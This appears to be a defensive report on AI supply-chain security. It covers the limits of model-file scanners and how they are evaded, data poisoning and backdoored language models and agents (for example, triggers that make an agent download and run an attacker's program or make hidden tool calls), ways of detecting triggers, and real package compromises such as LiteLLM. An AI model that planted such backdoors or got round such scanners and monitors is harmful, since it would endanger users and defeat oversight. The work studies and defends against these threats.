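| Tool | What it checks | Qin and colleagues: missed / false alarms | Digregorio and colleagues: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 8.4% / 4.9% | 8.8% / 6.3% |
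| PickleScan | Forbidden and approved functions | 0% / 28.7% | Not tested |
| Fickling | Approved functions | 1.2% / 99.5% | 0% / 37.8% |
| PyTorch restricted loading | Approved functions, during loading | Not tested | 0% / 37.8% |
| *PickleBall* | Functions the library needs, during loading | Not tested | 0% / 20.5% |
| DITTO | How the file uses each function | 0% / 0.7% | Not tested |
| ModelTracer | A few suspicious actions, in a running model | Not tested | 47.5% / 0.4% |
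| MOAT | All unexpected actions, in a running model | Not tested | 26.2% / 0% |

The percentages from Qin and colleagues leave out files that a scanner failed to analyse, and ModelScan analysed only 79.3% of the files. Fickling can also enforce a longer approved list during loading, which probably explains why its false alarms differ so much between the tests. MOAT's 26.2% represents 21 models, 18 of which did little more than print a message. Its developers consider all 21 harmless to the computer and count no misses under their own labels. A buyer could reasonably disagree, because there is no good reason for a model to run a stranger's code, even code that only prints a message.

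The choice of harmless models matters even more. Of the 959 in DITTO's test, 706 came from files that Hugging Face's scanner had failed to process or wrongly labelled unsafe, so the collection was unusually hard for the older scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) found no false alarms from PickleScan on 3,000 popular models, but it used only models that had already passed Hugging Face's scanners, including its version of PickleScan. The true false-alarm rate for a typical download probably lies in between.

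Malicious models are also rare, so even a low false alarm rate can leave a model hub with far more false alarms than malicious models. If DITTO's 0.7% rate held across the 77,974 files in MOAT's survey, it would produce roughly 550 false alarms alongside the 23 malicious models. Marlpit considers about ten models a year, so even PickleScan's 28.7% rate would give it only about three false alarms a year to investigate, which is acceptable in exchange for missing fewer attacks.

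### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

Pradhan and colleagues tested five open-source scanners against attacks designed to evade them. They put malicious code into 1,000 models in each of three ways, producing 3,000 malicious files. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none. Fickling caught all 3,000 but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. ModelTracer caught 2,681 with no false alarms, a much better result than it had in the comparison by Digregorio's team.

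PyTorch's restricted loading stopped every file in two of the groups but only 39 of 1,000 in the third. The researchers also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face, and none of its five scanners flagged the one from the third group.

All three attacks depend on the victim installing or downloading something besides the model. Installing an attacker's package may be harmful whether or not the victim loads the model, so the results are as much evidence about careless installation as about scanners. Requests to install extra packages are also fairly unusual. Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 files listing packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. A buyer should check the publisher's installation instructions as closely as the weights.

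A scanner can also fail because it unpacks a file differently from the framework and so reads the wrong part. Qin and colleagues tried ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven such files from an earlier evasion study, and none of the three could complete a scan. When a supplier says a scanner "found nothing", the scanner may never have read the part that would run. Marlpit asks suppliers which scanner they used, on what date, and whether it finished.

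With TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, an attacker may not need forbidden functions. A saved TensorFlow model is a graph of operations that the framework runs, and TensorFlow's security documentation warns that models are programs. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, used an AI agent to search TensorFlow's source code for legitimate operations that can be stored in a model file and can read or write files or exchange data over a network. Some exist for purposes such as debugging, so a scanner that looks for obviously dangerous names misses them.

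Nabeel and Starov, of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, built two demonstrations around a trivial model. One sent a private file to an outside server when the victim asked the model for a prediction, after the model had loaded without incident. The other downloaded a malicious program and saved it to disk. Nabeel and Starov propose using a language model to look for suspicious sequences of operations, but they give no detection rate. They still recommend a sandbox for any untrusted model, even one that has passed every scan.

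In tests, MOAT caught all four attacks that run only when a model makes predictions, because it monitored the models during prediction as well as loading. Its large survey of Hugging Face monitored only loading, so it would have missed such attacks. MOAT also has no defence against malicious code that detects monitoring and behaves normally, though its developers know of no model in circulation that contains such code.

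### Where flagged models end up

Hugging Face shows scan results on a model's page, but a developer who loads the model from a program may never see them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, by researchers at Adelaide University and the company ElevexAI Systems, traces flagged models into the software that uses them. The researchers started with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database by January 2026. Models were flagged for code that runs during loading, unsafe operations that run later, and hidden changes to a model's architecture. The researchers searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for each model's exact name. They also used Hugging Face's records to find applications hosted on the site that referred to the flagged models, and other models fine-tuned from them.

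| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly ready-to-run container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, 43 of them also flagged |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

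One model that sorts text by sentiment appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 applications. Of the 24 models that other people had fine-tuned from it, only four had moved to safetensors. A reference does not always mean that someone is at risk, since the model with the most references was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. The search could not show whether the code ever ran, and it would have missed programs that assemble a model's name from parts.

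To find out how programmers load these models, the researchers then took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests, and replaced each flagged name with a common marker. They turned each file into a graph of how values move through the program and used an algorithm to find recurring arrangements around the marker. This left 195 patterns in four groups: programmers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only under some condition.

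None of the patterns included code to verify a hash, a signature or the model's origin. Their conditions tested only practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on disk. This is good evidence that verification is not a normal part of public code. However, an algorithm that searches for common patterns will miss a check that only a few careful programmers use, and a company might verify models in its build pipeline instead.

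A closer look at the most common frameworks found 533 places where a program loaded a flagged file in the way the flag warned about. In 272 of them, the programmer used a function with no safeguard, and in the other 261, the programmer omitted or switched off an available safeguard. The second number may be too high for up-to-date systems, because it includes calls that don't explicitly turn on PyTorch's restricted loading, which current versions apply by default. Separately, in 48 places the program explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run.

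All these figures are based on scanner results, and a flag does not prove that a file is malicious. Qin and colleagues judged the flagged model with the most derivatives, a YOLO model from Ultralytics with 100, to be harmless because it uses the suspicious function only to rebuild itself. They also inspected all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Of the 8,859 files with scan results, Hugging Face had marked another 2,998, about a third, as "caution", and users can easily ignore a warning that appears so often.

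### Accepting, converting, isolating or refusing a model

Marlpit's procedure combines several checks because each misses something. It applies to every model the company downloads, including new versions of models already in use.

1. Record the exact revision and download it to an isolated machine that holds no credentials. List every file, along with any package or script that the publisher asks users to install. Refuse the model if nobody can review those extras.
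2. Scan all the files. Refuse the model if a reviewer confirms malicious code. Treat an unfinished scan as a failure, and have a person investigate any other flag.
3. If the weights are in safetensors or a similar format, load them with repository code switched off. If the model won't work without that code, review it and keep a fixed copy, or refuse the model.
4. If only a pickle file exists, load it on the isolated machine with restricted loading on, and save the weights as safetensors. Compare the two versions' answers on the same test inputs, then delete the original.
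5. If restricted loading blocks the file, find out which function caused it. If the function has an innocent explanation and the business needs the model, run it permanently on a machine with no credentials and no outbound connections.
6. Before approving any model, load it in a sandbox and make several predictions while recording the files it opens, the programs it starts and its network connections. Refuse the model if any of these remains unexplained.
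7. Sign the approved files and add them to the register.

Conversion removes instructions from the file but copies the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in the weights would remain. Marlpit applied the procedure to its base model and to three others that staff had requested.

| Model | What the team found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | Safetensors weights, an architecture that Transformers already includes, and an old pickle copy of the weights | Accept; delete the pickle copy so that no program can load it by mistake |
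| Classifier for complaint letters | Pickle only; restricted loading works | Convert |
| Damage detector for photographs | Pickle only; restricted loading blocks a function that the model uses to rebuild one layer | Isolate; ask the publisher for a safer format |
| Handwriting reader | Needs repository code and a package by an unknown author | Refuse |

The team also checked the test inference server it had found through a cloud bill. A data scientist had saved the old weights there as a pickle file and turned off restricted loading to make them work. The file had no signature, and several people could have replaced it since then. The team deleted it without opening it and installed the signed version 3.

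## Guarding against poisoned data and backdoored models

A model with a backdoor in its weights would have passed all of Marlpit's checks on model files. During training, software adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model predicts the training text well. If some of that text pairs an unusual phrase with a particular response, the model learns that pairing too. Microsoft (2026), in a post on detecting backdoored models, compares the learned pairing to a conditional instruction.

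A scanner that looks for suspicious functions can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoored model can use the same functions as a clean one. Its arrays can also have the same names and shapes, with only their values changed. An attacker can create such a model through data poisoning, which means planting text where a developer will collect it for training, or by training a finished model further and uploading the altered copy.

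### Where poison enters

| Poisoned material | Who could plant it in Marlpit's case | What it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data, the huge text collection behind the base model | Anyone who can get text onto a web page that the developer collects | The base model and possibly every model fine-tuned from it | Marlpit replaces the model; only the developer could retrain it |
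| Fine-tuning data | Staff who edit claims; customers whose words appear in them | Marlpit's own version | Remove the records and fine-tune the base model again |
| Retrieved documents | Customers and repairers who send in letters and estimates | Answers that draw on the document; the weights stay the same | Delete the document from the index |

Poison is easiest to plant, and to remove, in the documents an assistant retrieves. A poisoned letter can affect answers the day it enters the index, either by giving the assistant false facts or through prompt injection. Marlpit labels every document with its sender, so it can delete everything from one source. Poisoned training data takes effect only after the next training run, but deleting it afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned.

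### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pre-training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be more text than anyone could plausibly plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested a fixed number of documents instead. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

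The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data for each of these eight set-ups. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time. The team measured this using perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

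Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training text raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked with more than 20 times as much clean text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained an existing 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. Marlpit therefore can't rely on having 40,000 claims to offset a small number of poisoned ones.

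Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

### Larger models and worse behaviour

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs an attacker's program when the trigger appears. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of three models, then used only clean data to train each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the download-and-run command at least once, so the figures below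 overstate the risk of any single attempt.

| Model size (weights) | Trigger: a file path containing a certain company's name | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability. The file-path trigger is particularly worrying because an employee of the named company would supply it just by asking for help with a file, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything once the agent is in use.

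This attack took far more poison than the gibberish one. 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the data, so 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In a test of a single model, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with only 2,500 documents and the rare string, so 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough for every backdoor. All three models also trained on the same amount of text. The results therefore show that the larger models retained the backdoor better, but they don't show that the number of documents needed stays constant as the training data grows.

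In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with poison that made models favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. At the highest dose, ordinary instruction training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but under 15% in one with 1.3 billion. The model sizes in the two studies barely overlap, and a vague preference may be easier to overwrite than a fixed command. Neither study shows what would happen in a commercial model many times larger.

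*SilentCall* (2026) reports that installing a backdoor that makes open-weight agents secretly call an extra tool also depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples the model saw. When poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice. Otherwise, the user received the same reply whether or not the agent made the hidden call.

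### Filtering data and freezing copies

A developer's earliest chance to stop poisoned data is before training. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poisoned text posted in public comments would get through developers' existing data processing. They examined 181,857 web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

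The filters therefore remove most of the poison, but an attacker could automate posting to the roughly 190,000 pages needed to get 250 documents into the final collection. This estimate is based on one developer's published filters and a simulation, and real sites may block some posts. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time, but they did not test these measures.

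Filtering fails when poisoned documents look like ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the trigger and the response as a fact, in the style of a technical note, worked much better as poison than imitation conversations. These documents have no conversation format for a filter to recognise, and a file path in them does not look suspicious. To stop the attack, a filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

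Freezing a dataset protects it from changes after it has been collected. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so a developer who downloads the pages later gets whatever they contain by then. Graf and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which researchers bought expired addresses on such lists, which would have let them change what later users downloaded. A developer can prevent this by keeping a copy of the pages, hashing it and checking the hash before each training run. Like a signature, the hash can't reveal poison that was there before the developer made the copy, so a planted Wikipedia edit would stay in the frozen version.

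Marlpit can do nothing about its base model's data, which the publisher doesn't disclose. It checks its own set of 40,000 claims against the hash recorded in its bill of materials. Before freezing the set, the data science team compared each claim with the change log in the claims system and looked for odd phrases that nearly always accompanied the same decision. The phrase search could reveal a crude trigger, but not one that depends on the meaning of a passage.

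### Searching for the trigger

A company that has only the finished model can try to make it reveal its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that relies on a side effect of poisoning: backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned training data.
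2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

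The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. The scanner was also tested on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies, and recovered a working trigger from most but not all of them.

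The method fails if the model has not memorised the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) applied it to a backdoor that responds to a prompt's meaning rather than a fixed phrase and found only weak signs of memorisation.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing such methods. They doubt that anyone can find a backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. Any model that switches to Spanish on request has something that works like a trigger, so a general search for unusual responses should produce many false alarms. Microsoft's scanner works without knowledge of the attacker's aim, and its result on the 13 clean models is some evidence against their view.

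Finding a backdoor's trigger is hard even when the defender knows the backdoor's aim. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues report testing search methods on models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. Two other methods never recovered it, because they kept finding different text that also made the model stop refusing requests.

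### Inspecting activations and comparing models

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the model's state from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, although the researchers had trained them without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives the result as an AUROC above 99%, meaning that in more than 99% of random pairs of a triggered and an ordinary prompt, the probe gave the triggered one the higher score.

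*LLM Forensics* (2026) reported almost perfect separation in models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German. The researchers split the activations into many features and found some that responded to the trigger. Disabling a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the language switch, but disabling certain other features did.

The probes from 2024 can detect a backdoor when its trigger appears, but they can't show beforehand that a model is clean, because until then there is nothing unusual to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods depend on prompts that activate the backdoor. Looking for permanent traces of a backdoor has worked less well. Hughes and colleagues examined the activations associated with refusing requests and found that in four of six models, these were almost identical in the backdoored versions and the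 clean one.

Haselhorst and colleagues search for backdoors without knowing the trigger by using a second model that they trust. They train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts on topics near the trigger also tend to rank highly, which gives an investigator a clue to the trigger.

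The researchers tested the method on eight backdoored models, using 518 groups of ten prompts. It scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 means that it ranked all the relevant groups first. Random ordering would have scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest score came from a model whose trigger was a fixed string. When the researchers acted as an attacker who knew about the method, they could hide the difference only by weakening the backdoor.

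The test was somewhat generous because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts on topics close to the triggers, expecting any large collection to include some. An investigator whose prompts never come near the trigger would see little. The method also needs a clean model to compare against. Marlpit could compare its fine-tuned version with the base model to look for anything added since the download, but this wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in the base model. To find one there, Marlpit would need a trustworthy model from another publisher.

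### Training the backdoor away

Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened one that made a model switch to German, and that the rate varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The fading preferences in the study by Graf and colleagues are the most encouraging result. But the command-running backdoor in the 4-billion-weight agent hardly changed over three stages of clean training, with success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%.

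Training designed to remove backdoors works better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This improved removal in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't use the trigger, but it gives no guarantee for other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that retraining is expensive and often needs adjusting for each model. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which training against bad behaviour made backdoors harder to detect. If a company retrains a suspect model and then sees no misbehaviour, it can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or just hasn't been triggered.

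### How much a downloader should spend

Researchers built every backdoored model described above. The security vendor Kaspersky predicts that malicious changes will be found in open models in 2027, according to IT-Online. There is better evidence of malicious code in model files, since Digregorio and colleagues found examples on Hugging Face. The lack of known backdoored models outside research is only weak reassurance, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered has no victims to report it.

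Laboratory backdoors may also be a poor guide to real ones. Hughes and colleagues found that cheap fine-tuning often made their models easier to manipulate even without the trigger, and changed their scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 10 percentage points. They doubt a company would deploy models with such obvious faults. A careful attacker would presumably leave fewer of them, so detection rates from these experiments may be too optimistic.

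Marlpit weighed the checks with this in mind. Its estimates, which are invented, cover a single model.

| Check | Estimated cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Known publisher, exact revision, frozen fine-tuning data | Half a day of staff time | Every model |
| Trigger search | One GPU for a day, half a day of staff time | Models that can call tools |
| Comparison with a trusted model | Three GPU-days, a week of a specialist's time | Only if another check raises suspicion |
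| Probes on a running model | Permanent engineering work | No |
| Training to remove a backdoor | Several weeks, with no way to confirm success | No; replace the model |

The trigger search takes relatively little compute because it runs the model without training it. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses. The scanner needs access to a model's weights, so Marlpit can't use it on the models from its two outside providers.

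Limiting what a model can do works against backdoors, whatever their trigger. Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions more practical than cleaning the data, because a backdoored agent can only do harm by issuing a command or calling a tool. They suggest minimal permissions, lists of allowed actions, and human approval for risky ones. Checking only the assistant's answers would miss the hidden calls described in *SilentCall*, so Marlpit has to check the tool calls as well.

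## Controlling software packages and agent extensions

Marlpit runs a handful of models but several hundred open-source packages, and an attacker could tamper with any of these packages to steal credentials. One is LiteLLM, which runs Marlpit's AI gateway. The company's bill of materials also lists it as a dependency of a testing tool that nobody had connected with the gateway. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026, and the October attack got past defences that LiteLLM had added after the March attack.

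### How the March attack worked

Developers' tools download packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. To publish a new version, a project's build pipeline sends the registry a token, which works like a password. The attackers got LiteLLM's token through Trivy, an open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities.

Akamai (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP stole an access token from Trivy's GitHub project by exploiting a badly configured workflow. About three weeks later, on 19 March, the group published a poisoned release of the scanner. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in build pipelines. Projects that requested an older version by its tag could therefore receive the malware.

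LiteLLM's build pipeline ran the scanner Trivy without specifying a version, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Scanners can often read a build pipeline's secrets, which in LiteLLM's case included the publishing token. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the attack on Trivy exposed the token.

On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that neither had a matching release in the project's GitHub repository. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to servers, then encrypted them and sent them to the attackers.

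Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered malware in LiteLLM when a bug in it crashed his computer and he traced the crash to the package. He then published his findings. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that one release of LiteLLM added a file that Python reads whenever it starts. The malware then started a second copy of Python, which read the file and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory.

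Sources disagree about how long the releases were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), says that the first went up at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined both about 40 minutes later. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) reports that the releases appeared at about 8:30 and that PyPI quarantined them at 11:25, nearly three hours later.

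The download counts also differ. Willison (2026) cites an analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over its longer period. The accounts seem to agree on when the exposure ended but not on when it began. PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable because PyPI runs the registry and records each upload. A company checking whether it installed a malicious version should search its logs for the whole morning.

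The damage lasted much longer than the exposure. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. This is a vendor's count, and a domain in the archive doesn't prove that anyone broke into that company.

Marlpit escaped by luck. Its testing tool accepted any version of LiteLLM, but the build pipeline had last run the evening before and didn't run again for two days.

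### The October attacks

Tensorlake is a cloud platform where developers run AI agents and agent-written code in isolated environments. On 8 October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported credential-stealing malware in version 0.5.144 of the npm package that developers install to use the platform. npm packages can run scripts during installation, and one of these scripts started the malware. Tensorlake's isolation gave no protection because developers install the package on their own computers and build machines.

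Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that detection took about 11 minutes. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, so at that rate about 13 copies would have been downloaded by then. The 11 minutes is the time to detection, not removal, and Mishcon de Reya is a law firm summarising other people's research.

LiteLLM has confirmed that its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis of the cause. In May, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform went into a public repository. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the platform and steal a GitHub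 token belonging to the organisation's owner. That token allowed the attacker to change any LiteLLM repository, and the attacker used this access to steal two engineers' tokens.

Early reports said the attacker had found the tokens in logs, but LiteLLM has since withdrawn parts of its first account.

After March, LiteLLM started signing its container images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the team relaxed the one-account rule at the start of the week of the attack so that two engineers could ship daily fixes. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. The altered pipeline took its code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm.

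Several security companies spotted the malware in the LiteLLM package within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). But the package remained on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes, and The Vanguard USA reports about 49,000 downloads. Fast detection protects only people who haven't yet installed the package, unless the registry acts equally fast.

### Which controls would have stopped them

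| Control | LiteLLM, March | Tensorlake, 8 October | LiteLLM, 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with hashes | Yes, unless someone updated during the exposure | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception |
| Three-day wait | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also covers container images |
| Install scripts switched off | No | Yes | No |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably | Possibly | No; LiteLLM already used them |
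| Build machines without production secrets | Less to steal | Less to steal | Less to steal from builds, but no help on a live gateway |

**Exact versions with hashes.** By default, an installer fetches the newest compatible version of a package. A lock file lists one exact version and a hash for every package, including dependencies, and the installer refuses anything else. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version during the March attack. The analysis that Willison cites found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it fixed the versions of its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

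Pinning a version number without a hash gives weaker protection. The attack on Trivy affected users who had pinned a version, because anyone who controls a repository can move a tag to different code. PyPI therefore advises projects to pin the components of their build workflows by hash. The same applies to container images. In October, the tags "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious build for more than two and a half hours.

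A lock file also has to change whenever a company updates its software. If an engineer had updated Marlpit's lock file on the morning of 24 March, the file would have recorded the malicious version's hash, and every server would then have installed that version.

**Install scripts.** Developers can set npm to ignore the scripts that packages run during installation. Daws (2026), in *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*, reports that the Tensorlake malware started from such a script, so this setting would have blocked it. Some harmless packages need their scripts to work, so a company has to approve those individually.

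The setting has no effect on malware that starts later. Both LiteLLM attacks used files that run when Python starts. A malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package, published in May, ran when a program imported it. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly, without the package. Marlpit now asks whether a few lines of its own code could replace a new dependency.

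**Short-lived publishing credentials.** An ordinary PyPI token works until someone revokes it, so a thief can use it long after the theft. Under PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, the build service proves which project it is working for and receives a token that soon expires. This would have blocked an upload with an old stolen token, which is why the table lists "probably" for March. However, the poisoned scanner was running inside LiteLLM's pipeline and might have been able to request a new token.

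In May, attackers compromised TanStack, a project that publishes popular JavaScript packages. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI &amp; More Packages* (2026) describes how their code ran inside TanStack's build, obtained a short-lived token and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The malicious versions carried valid provenance attestations because TanStack's own pipeline had built them.

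PyPI points out that a buyer can still use attestations to detect a release that did not come from a project's usual pipeline. This check could have raised an alarm in March but not in October, when the usual pipeline produced the malware. In mid-November, LiteLLM switched from a stored signing key to temporary ones, but a hijacked pipeline can still sign whatever it builds.

**Build machines without production secrets.** A build machine runs code from hundreds of outside developers, so it should hold no secrets worth stealing. Marlpit's build machine can download packages and hand over a finished build, but it has no provider keys, database passwords or access to claims. A separate machine, which runs none of the downloaded packages, signs and installs the build. A publisher can separate its pipeline in the same way, so that a scanner never runs where the publishing token is available. LiteLLM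 rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments after March.

A malicious version of LiteLLM that reached production would still find the gateway's provider keys. The October malware searched the gateway's database for stored provider credentials, and The Vanguard USA reports that the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours. Marlpit's separate build machine would therefore help only if someone noticed the malware before the gateway received the update.

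### How long to wait

Installers can be set to impose a waiting period, ignoring any package version younger than a set age. This gives other people time to find and remove malware. PyPI uses three days as its example, and the common Python installers pip and uv support the setting.

A company that waits *W* hours before installing new releases is safe from a malicious release that the registry removes after *E* hours, if *E* is less than *W*. The table applies a 72-hour wait to the reported times. It includes Telnyx, another PyPI package that TeamPCP compromised in March.

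| Malicious release | Reported time | Time to spare with a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min (PyPI) | 69 h 28 min |
| Telnyx, March | 3 h 42 min (PyPI) | 68 h 18 min |
| Tensorlake, October | 11 min, to detection only (Mishcon de Reya) | Up to 71 h 49 min |
| LiteLLM, October, PyPI | 1 h 44 min (Help Net Security) | 70 h 16 min |
| LiteLLM, October, container images | 2 h 34 min (Help Net Security) | 69 h 26 min |

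Even a four-hour wait would have been long enough to avoid every release with a known removal time, though by only 18 minutes in the case of Telnyx. A one-day wait would have left a margin of more than 20 hours. The extra two days allow for slower discoveries, such as one on a Friday night.

These cases probably make waiting look better than it is, because undiscovered malware can't appear in the table. If a malicious release stayed hidden for ten days, a company with a three-day wait would install it on the fourth day and could run it for a week. An attacker who knows that companies wait can program the malware to do nothing until the wait is over. Scanners may still recognise the code during the wait, but nobody would see a crash or a suspicious connection.

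Waiting also relies on someone else discovering the attack first. The March attack was exposed when a user's computer crashed, and if every user had waited three days, that crash would have come three days later. The October attack is more reassuring because security companies that examine new releases found it within minutes, without a victim's report. Such scrutiny is more likely for a package with millions of downloads than for an obscure one.

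A three-day wait also delays security fixes, leaving the company vulnerable just after each fix has shown attackers where the flaw is. LiteLLM warns that AI agents can use a published patch to work out an attack before users have upgraded.

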